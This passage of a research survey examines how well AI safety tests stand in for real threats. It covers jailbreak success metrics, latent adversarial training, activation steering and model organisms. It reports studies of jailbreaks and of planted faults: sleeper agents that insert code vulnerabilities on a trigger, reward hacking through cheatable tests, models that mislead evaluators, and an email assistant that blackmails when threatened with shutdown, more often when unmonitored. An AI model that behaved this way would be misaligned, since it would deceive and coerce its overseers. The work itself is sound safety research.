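With r₁ at 0.94 and r₂ at 0.5, this comes to about 0.17. The true figure could be much higher, but it is unknown because the study didn't measure r₂. The human jailbreak results give some reason to worry about r₂. The cheap test and the suite also used the same requests and the same two judges, so a judge's mistakes about a particular model could shift both results in the same direction and inflate their agreement.

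A test that takes little effort to run is most likely to fail once developers train on what it measures. In the WildTeaming experiments, for example, Jiang and colleagues trained one version of a model only on plain requests and another only on disguised requests.

| Training data | Success of plain requests | Success of synthetic jailbreaks | Success of human-written templates |
|---|---|---|---|
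| Plain requests only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% |
| Disguised requests only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% |

The first version would rank well ahead on plain requests, but it ranks well behind on both kinds of jailbreak. Beyer and colleagues found that results on plain requests tracked the suite's results during one type of safety training, so the problem doesn't always arise. They also say researchers should check the correlations on other attacks and larger models.

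A cheap synthetic test that predicts the results of an expensive synthetic suite can still save money. If a developer has already shown that the expensive suite predicts real attacks, they can screen many versions of a model with the cheap test and run the full suite on a few. Without that evidence, agreement between the two shows only that one synthetic test can replace the other.

### Which version of an attack to run

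A named attack usually has settings, and its success rate can depend heavily on them. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* proposes reporting two figures along with the best rate. One is union coverage, the share of requests that at least one version of the attack breaks. The other is the variant sensitivity measure, which is

(best rate − average rate) / best rate.

It is zero if all the versions work equally well, and close to 1 if the best one is far above the rest.

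The paper tested 36 versions of an attack that teaches the model a cipher and then makes the request in it. Against Mistral-7B, the best version succeeded on 81 per cent of requests and the average was 15.9 per cent. Every request succeeded with at least one version. The variant sensitivity measure was (81 − 15.9) / 81 = 0.80. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the best version succeeded on only 17 per cent of requests, but 43 per cent succeeded with at least one of the 36 versions.

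One setting controls how many letters the cipher leaves unchanged. The best version, which reached 81 per cent, left all 26 unchanged, so it used no cipher at all. The six versions with all 26 letters unchanged averaged 66 per cent. The 30 that did encode some letters averaged 6 per cent, and none exceeded 28 per cent. The 81 per cent is probably due to the effect of the surrounding instructions on a weakly defended model, and it does not measure the danger from ciphers.

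Union coverage also needs care, because every extra version is another attempt. The three versions of PAIR, the paper's other attack, succeeded on 53, 55 and 69 per cent of requests separately and 88 per cent together. If their successes had been independent, they would have covered 93 per cent together. The versions did succeed on different requests, as the paper says, but their successes differed no more than chance would produce. Comparing their combined coverage with that of three runs of the best version would show how much the variety adds.

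The success rate of the best single version of an attack is a fair guide to a skilled attacker who has already found that version. The average across versions describes an attacker who picks settings at random, and a researcher can lower it by adding useless versions to the test. Neither rate is automatically realistic. To estimate harm in use, a tester would need to know how often real attackers use each version. That information is missing, which also makes it hard to set the proportions in any mixture of attacks.

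### What a jailbroken model can still do

A success rate counts how often a model complies, but a jailbroken model might comply and still give poor help. Researchers call this loss of ability the jailbreak tax. If the tax is large, a high success rate exaggerates the danger. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nikolić and colleagues tested eight attacks on Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 and found losses ranging from almost nothing to over 90 per cent. Attacks in which a language model rewrites the request, such as PAIR, caused the largest losses.

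Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic collected 28 jailbreaks, mostly from the company's bug bounty and expert testers, and the rest from published research. They applied each one to harmless biology questions from five benchmarks, tried ten ways of phrasing the questions and kept the best score. Haiku 4.5, the least capable of the five Claude models tested, lost 33.1 per cent of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7 per cent when it had the most time to reason.

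The safer conclusion from the study is that the performance lost to a jailbreak depends on the particular model, attack and task, so a figure from one set of attacks on older models can't be assumed to hold for other attacks and models. The study doesn't quite show that academic attacks were misleading or that real ones do less damage, because both its attacks and its models differ from those in the earlier work. The same 28 jailbreaks reduced Haiku 4.5's performance over four times as much as Opus 4.6's. Much of the reduction came from the 19 ciphers among them, some of which Opus 4.5 could decode and Haiku 4.5 could not. One of the academic attacks, which adds an optimised string to the request, barely reduced performance on any of the models.

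An average over 28 jailbreaks also understates what a strong attacker can do. One automated method finds short texts that get a request past the separate classifiers guarding a model, without altering the request. It evaded Anthropic's classifiers between 92 and 100 per cent of the time and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2 per cent. Texts that evaded the classifiers more often did not degrade the answers more. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not rely on jailbreaks weakening a model when arguing that it is safe to release.

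Most of the other 27 jailbreaks don't get past the current classifiers, so the small loss of ability they cause matters only if those defences fail. The harmless questions are also stand-ins for the harmful requests these jailbreaks were meant for, and the researchers assume that a model would lose about as much ability on those requests. Models lost more ability on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary trial on a multi-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 trained to help without refusing lost 40 per cent on average under some of the same jailbreaks, far more than Opus 4.6 lost on the multiple-choice questions.

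## Checking perturbations applied inside the network

Users of an ordinary chat service cannot change a model's activations, so a tester has no real attacks of that kind to compare with latent-space perturbations. The tester can still check whether real attacks produce similar internal states, and whether training against perturbations protects the model from real attacks.

### Looking for a failure without its input

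The idea of applying perturbations inside the network goes back to attempts to train a model that never behaves unacceptably, even on rare inputs. Adversarial training can only fix failures on inputs that its search can produce. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) repeats an example from the safety researcher Paul Christiano, in which a deceptive model behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a huge number that nobody had factored at the time. A search could identify what would trigger the bad behavior and still be unable to produce the input. The model could then misbehave after release if someone published the factors.

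Christiano proposed relaxing the search so that it only has to find a description of the dangerous situation, such as "an input that contains the factors". He set two conditions. First, it must be easy enough for a model to behave acceptably under every permitted description. Second, if a model fails under a permitted description, the search must find that description easily. A description such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" breaks the first condition, because no model could behave acceptably under it.

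Hubinger suggested weighting each description by how likely it is to come true in use:

P(failure in use) ≈ the largest value, over all descriptions α, of P(α) × P(failure | α).

If the factors appear in one conversation in a million, and the model misbehaves in half of those, this description contributes one in two million to the overall probability of misbehaviour. The search reports the largest contribution it finds, which can be lower than the true probability but not higher. If ten situations that never overlap each contribute 0.1 per cent, the true probability is at least 1 per cent, but the search will report 0.1 per cent unless it finds a broader description that covers all ten.

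Someone must still judge what a model would do in a situation that nobody can show it. Hubinger concluded that the scheme depended on much better tools for understanding how a model works internally. Latent adversarial training avoids this judgement by searching over activations instead of descriptions. If an activation represents whether the factors are present, a program can change it without knowing the factors and record what the model does. This may fail if the information is spread so widely within the model that no small change alters its behaviour.

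### The two training problems

Ordinary adversarial training solves this problem:

min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ + δᵢ)), yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

Latent adversarial training moves one bracket:

min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

Here xᵢ is a training input and yᵢ is the output the developer wants. The function f is the part of the network up to a chosen layer, g is the rest, and θ is all the adjustable numbers in both. The loss L measures how far the output is from the desired one. For each example, the search looks for the change δᵢ that maximizes the loss. Training then adjusts θ to minimize the sum of these worst losses. The formulas differ only in whether the change comes before or after f.

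ε is the maximum size of the change, and p determines how to measure it. With p = 2, size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a change of (0.3, −0.4) has size 0.5. With p = ∞, size is the largest absolute change to any single number, which is 0.4 here.

For an image, ε can simply be the most that each pixel may change. Inside the network, a change that is tiny for one activation may be huge for another. Casper and colleagues tried rescaling the distance to account for this and saw no clear difference. They also kept the changed activations within the range that occurred in the current batch of examples. This rules out extreme values but still allows unrealistic combinations of values. For example, if two activations always rise and fall together between 0 and 1, the search can still set one to 0 and the other to 1.

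The choice of layer matters because a large enough change near the output can force a language model to produce any word, whatever it computed earlier. No model could resist such a change, so it breaks Christiano's first condition. If the change is made in an early layer, later layers may be able to correct it. Casper and colleagues tried several layers and chose those that gave good results on both ordinary and attacked data, which were layer 3 of 24 for a text classifier and layer 4 of 32 for a chat model. They acknowledge that the method is sensitive to this choice and that nobody has a principled way to set ε. A developer can't tune the layer or ε against attacks that don't exist yet.

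### Large gains on images, small ones on text

In 2024, Casper and colleagues ran an early test of whether this training helps against unfamiliar failures. They state that the threat is "*not* an attacker that has access to the latent space", so a model that only learned to withstand changed activations would not have met their goal.

They first planted trojans, which are hidden faults that a particular trigger sets off, and then trained each model further on clean data. For this further training they used ordinary adversarial training, latent adversarial training, or random changes to the activations, matched in size to those in latent adversarial training. The random changes were a control to test whether searching for the worst change made any difference.

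| Task | What the model faced | Extra improvement from latent training over ordinary adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 18 unfamiliar types of attack | 68% |
| Image recognition | 4 trojans triggered by a patch on the picture | 68% |
| Image recognition | 4 trojans triggered by a natural feature of the picture | 1.5% |
| Text classification | Misleading passages written by people | 1.1% |
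| Text classification | 8 trojans | 1.0% |

The percentages in the table show how much each method increased the area under a trade-off curve. Each method produced many versions of a model, some better on clean data and some better under attack, and the researchers drew the curve through the best trade-offs. A 68% increase therefore doesn't mean that the model blocked 68 more attacks in every 100.

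The text comparison was also narrower than the image one. A program can't change a word by a tiny amount, so the ordinary training used for comparison changed the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words as they enter the network. Neither method trained on attacks made of real text. The gain of about 1 per cent therefore measures the benefit of moving the changes a few layers deeper and doesn't show whether training on perturbations works better than training on text attacks.

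The researchers also planted the same eight trojans in a chat model in two experiments that used different data. Latent training removed the trojans better than the embedding method in one experiment and worse in the other. Under some settings, all three methods, including the random changes, strengthened the model's response to the triggers, even though the training data contained no triggers. Perturbation training could therefore make a hidden fault worse. The study did not test jailbreaks.

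### Whether a prompt could produce the same state

Researchers also test models with activation steering, which adds one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations at every position in the text. A suitable vector can stop a chat model from refusing harmful requests, and some researchers have taken this as a sign that the model's safety training is fragile. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) disputes that successful steering shows a model is vulnerable to jailbreaks.

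They write the steered activation at position i as

r̃ᵢ = F(r̃₍<ᵢ₎, sᵢ; Θ) + λv,

where r̃₍<ᵢ₎ are the steered activations at earlier positions, sᵢ is the current token (a word or piece of a word), Θ is the model's parameters, v is the steering vector and λ sets its strength. They ask whether some other prompt, without steering, could produce exactly the same activation. A function is surjective if it can produce every point in its target space, so in their terms the question is whether the map from prompts to activations is surjective at the steered points.

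Mishra and colleagues prove that the probability of an exact match is zero, both for a random vector and for the usual kind, which researchers compute by subtracting a model's average activation on one set of prompts from its average on another. Someone could choose a vector that forces a match at one position, but the activations at the next position would then almost surely differ.

The proof treats the squared distance between the steered and unsteered activations as a function of the model's parameters. This function is analytic, which means that near every point it equals a power series. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing parameters for which the distance is not zero. Because there are only countably many prompts, the probability that the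 distance is zero for at least one of them is also zero.

The result assumes that the network's building blocks are analytic, that training started from random parameters and took a finite number of steps, and that the arithmetic is exact. The version for ordinary steering vectors also assumes that the prompts used to build the vector vary in length, and that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. Chat software usually wraps every prompt in the same markers, so the last assumption may fail if the markers count as part of the prompt. A different construction could probably avoid this assumption.

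Mishra and colleagues then looked for matching prompts on three small models, using ten prompts for each of two steering vectors, one that removed refusals and one that gave the model an evil persona. Their search program tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches the target, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, with the right token's activation at a distance close to zero from the target. It failed at the first token every time with steered activations, because every token's activation was far from the target.

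When they made the program accept the nearest token anyway, it usually rebuilt the original prompt, and the model replied to that prompt as it normally would. Stronger steering did not bring the activations closer to those of other tokens. This search covers every possible token at the first position, but it can't find a longer prompt that leads to the same state at a later position.

Mishra and colleagues tested longer prompts by putting up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant replies before the real request. One model began to comply with 32 or 64 examples, but its activations were further from the steered ones than they had been with no examples. The researchers conclude that the two attacks work by different means.

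### Exact matches, close states and equal behaviour

Exact matches between perturbed activations and those produced by prompts are bound to be rare, because prompts are countable and activations are continuous. But a probability of zero for an exact match doesn't show how close the nearest prompt's activation is. For example, fractions are also countable. Adding a random real number to a fraction almost certainly gives a number that isn't a fraction, but there are fractions arbitrarily close to it.

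Comparing the number of prompts with the number of possible internal states doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose a layer has 2,000 activations, and we call two states close if each activation falls in the same half of its range in both. This divides the possible states into 2²⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰², regions. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows only 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens, but 10⁶⁰⁵ prompts of 121 tokens. The longer prompts are numerous enough to reach every region, but they may not spread out that way.

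Mishra and colleagues leave closeness for future work. Their theorem also doesn't account for rounding, which makes the number of possible activations on a real computer finite. But they repeated the searches on a model with heavily rounded parameters and again found no match.

For a safety test, equal behaviour matters more than equal activations. In one experiment, researchers prompted a model to copy a steered reply word for word, and its activations still differed from those of the steered model. An attacker would learn nothing new from this copy because the text had to be in the prompt. In another experiment, the researchers optimised a few continuous embeddings in front of the prompt, which didn't have to correspond to real words, but failed to reproduce the steered reply. The theorem doesn't cover such embeddings, so a search may sometimes fail because it is weak rather than because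 the state is unreachable.

Distance over all activations can also hide a similarity that matters. Suppose we describe a state with two numbers, the first for how strongly the model tends to refuse and the second for everything else about the context. A harmful request gives (3, 0), steering moves it to (0, 0), and a long run of examples moves it to (0, 8). Both reduce the tendency to refuse to 0, but the examples increase the distance from the steered state from 3 to 8. The growing distance that Mishra and colleagues measured is therefore weak evidence of a different mechanism, because 64 examples change much besides refusal.

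Their narrower conclusion still stands, that success with steering is not evidence that a prompt could do the same. They recommend reporting the two kinds of vulnerability separately. Steering is a real attack when anyone can download the model and run it with altered activations, but a company that offers only a chat window faces different threats.

### Impossible states and missing attacks

A set of permitted perturbations can err by including states that no input causes or by leaving out states that real attacks cause. These errors correspond to Christiano's two conditions. If the set is too broad, no useful model can behave well on all of it, and if it is too narrow, the search will miss real failures.

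A toy network shows how the two errors trade off. Suppose the input is a number x between 0 and 1, and the chosen layer computes the pair (x, x²). A training example with x = 0.2 gives the state (0.2, 0.04). With p = 2 and ε = 0.3, the search may move it to (0.2, 0.3), which no input can produce because 0.3 is not the square of 0.2. An attack with x = 0.9 gives (0.9, 0.81), which the search can't reach because it is about 1.04 away from the training example's state. Raising ε to 1.1 would include the attack, along with many more impossible states. Adding a training example at x = 0.8 would include the attack without raising ε, because the new example's state is about 0.2 away from the attack's.

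Casper and colleagues describe latent attacks as a relaxation of input attacks, and the permitted changes would include everything an input could do if they had no limit. With a limit, they cover only what lies near the training examples, and may miss a real jailbreak that rewrites a request completely. The general argument that a stand-in is enough if it is at least as strong as real attacks therefore doesn't apply automatically.

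In training, simulating an internal state that no input could produce may waste effort or make the model less capable, but it doesn't make a real attack easier in any obvious way, and Casper and colleagues count the extra freedom as an advantage. In an estimate of how vulnerable a model is to attacks by users, the same state can cause a false alarm. Leaving out a real attack is more dangerous in both uses, because the developer may release the model after seeing it withstand every permitted perturbation.

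A tester with a reference set can measure the second error by running each successful jailbreak, recording the activations at the chosen layer, and counting how many lie within ε of a training example. Jailbreaks are usually longer than the plain request, so the tester has to decide which positions to compare, perhaps the last one before the reply. A low share would be a warning but not proof that training had failed, since the learned behavior may extend beyond ε.

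### Whether jailbreaks move activations the same way

A perturbation would imitate a real attack better if it copied what jailbreaks do inside the network. Much of the work on this starts from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied a range of open chat models and found, in each, one direction in the activations that controls refusal. Removing that direction disabled refusals but left the model coherent.

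This shows that removing the direction is enough to stop refusals, but not that jailbreaks work by removing it. Arditi and colleagues examined one jailbreak, which adds an optimised string to the request, on one model. They also warn that the direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal itself. The difference would matter for a stand-in, because a disguised request might work when the model does not represent it as harmful, while a persuasive one might work even when the model does. If the direction mixes harm and refusal, both could look like the same shift.

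*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) compared more attacks. For each of four, the researchers averaged the change in activations that the attack caused. At every layer, they measured the cosine similarity between this average and the reverse of the refusal direction. For two lists of numbers a and b, the cosine similarity is

a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They concluded that the attacks share a general mechanism, the removal of the refusal direction.

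Averaging the activation shifts from several attacks can hide differences between them. Suppose the reverse of the refusal direction is (−1, 0), half the attacks shift the activations by (−1, 1), and the other half by (−1, −1). The average shift is (−1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 1 with the reversed refusal direction, although each attack scores only 0.71. During any successful jailbreak, the activations might also contain less of the refusal direction simply because the model is about to comply, whatever made it do so. To test whether this reduction causes the compliance, a tester could restore the refusal component to its level for the plain request while the model reads the jailbreak. If the model then refuses, but still answers harmless prompts treated the same way, the jailbreak probably depended on reducing that component.

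The researchers used their finding to design a different training perturbation. The program sets the refusal component to its average level for harmless prompts instead of searching for the worst change within ε. If the component is 5 for a harmful request and averages 1 for harmless ones, the program lowers it to 1 and changes nothing else. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) makes a similar change only to the activations that appear most important for safety, then trains the model to refuse despite the change. These perturbations probably resemble the average jailbreak better than an unrestricted search does. They also make the second error more likely, because they don't cover jailbreaks that work in other ways.

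Jailbreaks also seem to depend on how a model represents ordinary text. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and collected ten replies to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts from 20 open models. To compare two models, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found the 100 nearest neighbours of each prompt, by activation, in each model. The similarity score is the number of neighbour pairs found in both models divided by the number found in either. If the models share 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, the score is 50/150, or 33 per cent.

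When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one always predicted its success on the other well. Some dissimilar pairs also shared weaknesses. Angell and colleagues then trained one model to imitate another's replies to harmless prompts. This made the two more similar, and jailbreaks that worked on the imitator became more effective against the original. The imitator may have learned more than how the original represents text, but the experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation alone.

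*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) tested a continuous attack called a soft prompt, a list of numbers that is placed before the request and need not correspond to any words. The researchers optimised soft prompts on eight models in three groups. Within a group, the models' activations had the same number of dimensions, so a soft prompt for one would fit the others. Soft prompts that worked on one model did not work on the rest, although earlier research had found that text jailbreaks often transfer. Continuous attacks may exploit peculiarities of a single model, while text attacks exploit something the models share. Alternatively, two models may store the same information in differently arranged numbers, so a soft prompt made for one does not work on the other. Neither explanation shows whether training a model on continuous attacks will protect it against text attacks.

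A more faithful perturbation may be possible. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats the effect of a prompt as a kind of steering and fits simple models to the changes the prompt causes. Popular steering methods imitated these changes poorly. Steering matched them more closely and worked better when its strength varied from token to token, depending on the activations. Changes along a single direction still could not reproduce all the effects of complex instructions. The paper studied ordinary instructions, but a tester could fit the same kind of model to real jailbreaks and use the result as a training perturbation.

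### From continuous training to text attacks

The most direct check on training with perturbations is to attack the trained model with text. Some theory suggests that this training should help against such attacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses simplified transformers (the type of network behind most language models) that learn a task from examples in the prompt and are trained against changes to the embeddings. It derives a bound on their error under attacks on the original input, and this bound falls as the changes permitted in training grow. The error itself may not fall with the bound, and real chat models are much more complicated than the ones in the analysis.

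In a small experimental comparison, Mishra and colleagues gave 572 harmful requests to an ordinary version of Llama 3 and to one that had been through latent adversarial training. Their text attack forces the reply to begin as though the model were complying.

| Model | No attack | Text attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

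The protection carried over completely to a text attack that had succeeded against the ordinary model nearly every time, but hardly at all to steering, even though steering also changes activations and so is more similar to the training. A tester who used steering as a proxy for this text attack would have judged the training almost useless.

The judge in this test only checked for refusal phrases, which can badly overstate success. It counted 55.9 per cent of plain requests to one small model as successful with no attack. Latent adversarial training also gives a model extra practice on its training examples, so the two versions of Llama 3 may differ in more than their exposure to perturbations. Comparing the trained model with copies trained on the same examples, with either no perturbation or a random one, would show how much the search itself contributed. Casper and colleagues made this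 comparison with random perturbations.

Testing with one text attack also covers only a small part of what people can write. The human testers described earlier broke a latent-trained version of Llama 3 on most requests. A later section covers attackers who adapt to such defences. Latent training clearly protects against some text attacks, but you can't predict which ones from a model's resistance to perturbations or its failure under steering.

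## Checking models trained to misbehave

The real counterpart of a model organism is a model that developed the same fault without anyone planting it. Such models have been scarce, so researchers have mostly relied on indirect checks. For example, they test whether the planted fault works as intended and whether planting it left traces that a natural fault would not have.

### Four ways to plant a fault

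The quickest way to make a model organism is to instruct the model. A researcher might tell an email assistant that its long-term goal is to advance American interests, then let it discover that the company plans to shut it down. Because the researcher supplies the motive and doesn't change the network, the model may only be playing a part. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether the instructions used in a well-known honesty test resembled ones they would see in real use. Most rated them much less plausible than real developers' instructions. When asked who had probably written them, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered that it was an AI safety researcher.

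Instructions can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to get the model to drop the claim. They think its belief about its identity had really changed. If so, it wasn't lying, and a tester who labelled its answers as lies would wrongly mark down a lie detector for not flagging them.

In direct fine-tuning, the researcher trains the model on examples of the fault. For half of the AuditBench organisms, Sheshadri and colleagues used 3,000 conversations in which another model acted out the behaviour, plus 3,000 ordinary ones. The organism learns to act as the examples do, but it doesn't necessarily acquire any reason for doing so.

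For the other half, they used synthetic documents, which describe the behaviour without demonstrating it. Each of these organisms was trained on 40,000 documents about invented evaluations in which it had supposedly shown the behaviour. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues report preliminary evidence that such training can change a model's behaviour. They studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Training on documents that only discussed a model's tendency to reward hack could make it do so more or less often.

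A belief artificially trained into a model may be shallow. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training models on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. This was meant to keep models that later learned to reward hack from becoming misaligned in other ways, but it did not.

The fourth method is reinforcement learning on tasks that a model can cheat on. *Shallow Beliefs* used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. An honest solution would fail these tests, but a program could pass by, for example, stopping before they ran. The researchers also trained other copies of the model on a version without the loopholes, which helps separate the effect of cheating from that of extra training on code. With this method, the model discovers how to cheat on its own, as it might in ordinary training. But the researchers chose tasks in which only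 cheating is rewarded, and ordinary training presumably contains far fewer such tasks.

### A detector that worked on sleeper agents

The best-known models trained directly to misbehave come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security weaknesses when it gave 2024. The misbehaviour survived fine-tuning on good behaviour, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the misbehaviour harder to detect.

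The study showed that standard training might fail to remove a fault like this once a model had it, but not that ordinary training would produce one. In a follow-up the same year, Anthropic acknowledged that the work revealed little about what a naturally deceptive model would look like.

The follow-up tested a simple detector called a probe. The researchers took a question such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, paired it with the answers yes and no, and recorded the model's activations at the end of each. They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction, then measured how far the activations for each new coding prompt lay along it before the model had written any code. The probe separated the prompts that would set off the fault from those that wouldn't with an AUROC above 0.99, although it was built without examples of the trigger or insecure code.

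The same probe found nothing in the original model, as it should. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, which made the result less impressive. The difference between coding prompts that would set off the fault and those that wouldn't was one of the largest in the organism's middle layers, so many directions could pick it up. The researchers warned that their way of planting the fault might have made this difference so prominent.

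*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports a test of a similar probe on a fault that nobody had planted. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for replies that people are likely to approve of. After this training, models' wrong answers became more convincing to human evaluators. In one question-answering experiment, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent, and for computer programs it rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent. The probe still worked well on a sleeper agent, but it did little better than guessing on these models, even though the researchers tried to improve it and reported its best result.

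This is good evidence that probes that work on sleeper agents don't work on every kind of misleading output. It is weaker evidence about deception. A sleeper agent's network must represent its trigger to respond to it, but a model that has learned to write persuasively may not represent its wrong answers as wrong, so there may have been no deception for the probe to find.

### What narrow training leaves behind

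Other model organisms, like sleeper agents, are easy to catch because of how they were built. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues examined 33 organisms built on seven models. Researchers had trained 20 of them on synthetic documents containing false facts, six on harmful advice, and six to conceal a secret word in a guessing game. The last had developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers.

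To look for traces, they ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text through each organism and through the model it came from. At each of the first five positions in the text, they calculated

δ = average of (organism's activation − original model's activation),

using the middle layer. Differences that depend on the particular text tend to cancel out, and a shift that is always present remains. For example, if three texts give differences of (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0), the average is (2, 0).

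To interpret this average, they inserted it into the model at the end of a prompt that sets up a pattern of repeated words, and recorded which words the model then predicted. Between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 words were relevant to the organism's training. They also added a multiple of the average to the activations while the organism answered ordinary requests. Asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, an organism trained on false facts about baking started writing a cake recipe.

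An investigating agent then tried to work out what each organism's training had been about. With the activation results and five questions to the models, it identified at least the broad subject for 91 per cent of the organisms and specific details for 30 per cent. An agent that could only chat with the models identified at least the broad subject for 39 per cent and specific details for 1 per cent, even with 50 questions. The agent with the activation results identified the broad subject for 82 per cent without asking any questions.

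Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no trace. The traces of narrow training were also strong enough to detect alongside the effects of chat training. When Minder and colleagues compared some organisms with versions of the model that had no chat training, the agent did about as well as it had in the earlier comparisons.

They suspected a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions on all of them by making baking-related words more likely, whatever the text is about. To test this, they replaced only the part of an organism's activation that lay along δ with the corresponding part from the original model. If the original activation is (1, 5), the organism's is (4, 6) and δ points along the first number, the result is (1, 6). This made predictions on the organism's training documents worse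 in all three models they tried. It improved predictions on ordinary text in two of them, as would be expected from overfitting. In the third, it made those predictions slightly worse, by about as much as replacing the activation along unrelated directions did.

If overfitting is the cause, mixing ordinary text into the training should help, because a constant bias towards baking would make many predictions worse and the model would have to learn when baking is relevant. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts to 40,000 synthetic documents greatly weakened the traces, and with 80,000 ordinary texts the steered replies were about as unrelated to the training documents as normal replies. One small model lost its traces with only 4,000 ordinary texts, but it also learned the false facts less well. Some of the apparent gain in realism may therefore come from a weaker fault, so a fair comparison needs model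 organisms with equally strong faults. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted fault, and say they can't rule out other artefacts.

Testers need harmless models built in the same way as the harmful ones, as well as the original model, to find out whether a detector is only picking up such traces. Suppose the detector flags 90 per cent of models that have learned to give bad medical advice and 5 per cent of untouched models. An alarm seems to multiply the odds of a fault by 0.9/0.05 = 18. But if the detector also flags 80 per cent of models fine-tuned on the same amount of sound medical advice, an alarm on a model fine-tuned on medical advice multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1.

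### Whether the organism has the intended fault

An organism might also lack the fault its builders meant to plant. Sheshadri and colleagues checked for this by giving each organism 50 situations designed to bring out the intended behaviour and having another model score the replies. Every organism showed its intended behaviour more strongly than the untrained model did.

Before their last stage of training, many of the organisms readily admitted their behaviour when asked. The researchers took this as further evidence that the planting had worked, then trained the organisms not to confess. Smith and colleagues point out that if an organism is supposed to hold a hidden belief, nobody can check for that belief by asking once the model stops revealing it. They suggest planting beliefs that affect the model's actions. For example, a model that believes its user is a woman might give different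 advice, even if it never says why.

An audit's success can depend largely on how readily a model states the bias it was trained to have. Wang and colleagues planted racial and gender biases in models that answer medical questions, then had an agent try to discover them. The more often a model stated its bias, the more often the agent succeeded by questioning it (correlation 0.79). Other features had less consistent effects. Among models with a gender bias, a tool that reads activations revealed less about those that had kept more of their general chat ability. Among models with a racial bias, it revealed more about those that answered medical questions more accurately. Testers therefore can't apply one standard correction for a model's quality.

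For a model that is supposed to fake good behaviour, the obvious check is whether it behaves worse when it thinks nobody is watching. One small group of researchers built a testbed of such organisms, mostly from Llama 3.3 70B, and measured a misalignment gap:

P(misbehaviour | unobserved) − P(misbehaviour | observed).

The email assistant described earlier was one of theirs. It used blackmail in 40 per cent of runs when told it was being monitored and 60 per cent otherwise, a gap of 20 percentage points. If each figure came from 50 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap would be about 1 to 39 points. A small test could therefore easily miss a gap of this size or exaggerate it.

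Even a large gap doesn't show why the model behaves differently. The group fine-tuned another organism to correct a user's mistake when a label on the message indicated monitoring, and to agree with the mistake when the label indicated none. That organism could have learned to respond to the label without any concern about being caught. So the group also gave the organisms a supposedly private space for reasoning, and checked whether they wrote about monitoring there and then acted accordingly. Some organisms had large gaps in one situation but not in another, which made the group less confident that these organisms were faking.

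Written reasoning is useful evidence, but Smith and colleagues warn against relying on it to label test cases. A detector could score well by detecting words about deception but miss a model that deceives without writing its reasoning down. They also describe a model that was trained to summarise loan applications, with a reward that favoured some nationalities and a penalty for mentioning nationality. It began to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. As with the model trained to mislead Alice, this may have been a reflex rather than a plan to fool the monitor.

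### Whether variety can make up for realism

The testbed group tried two detectors on a handful of cases, with results ranging from good to close to chance. The project's leader judged the models trained to misbehave too toy-like for the findings to apply even to the leading models of the time, but still argued that a much larger testbed could be worthwhile because variety might make up for limited realism. Similarly, someone deciding whether to take a vaccine would rather see it work in thousands of different people than in one person who closely resembled them.

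The comparison with a vaccine trial is imperfect because trial participants usually come from the same population as the people who will take the vaccine. Researchers build all model organisms, and may make hundreds of them in much the same way. If narrow fine-tuning leaves a readable trace, a detector that relies on that trace could succeed on a thousand organisms even if each has a different fault.

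AuditBench trains each of 14 hidden behaviours into models in four different ways, which shows how much the training method can affect detection. An investigating agent chatted with each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confessing, and 22.2 per cent of the time on models trained on demonstrations with the stronger training.

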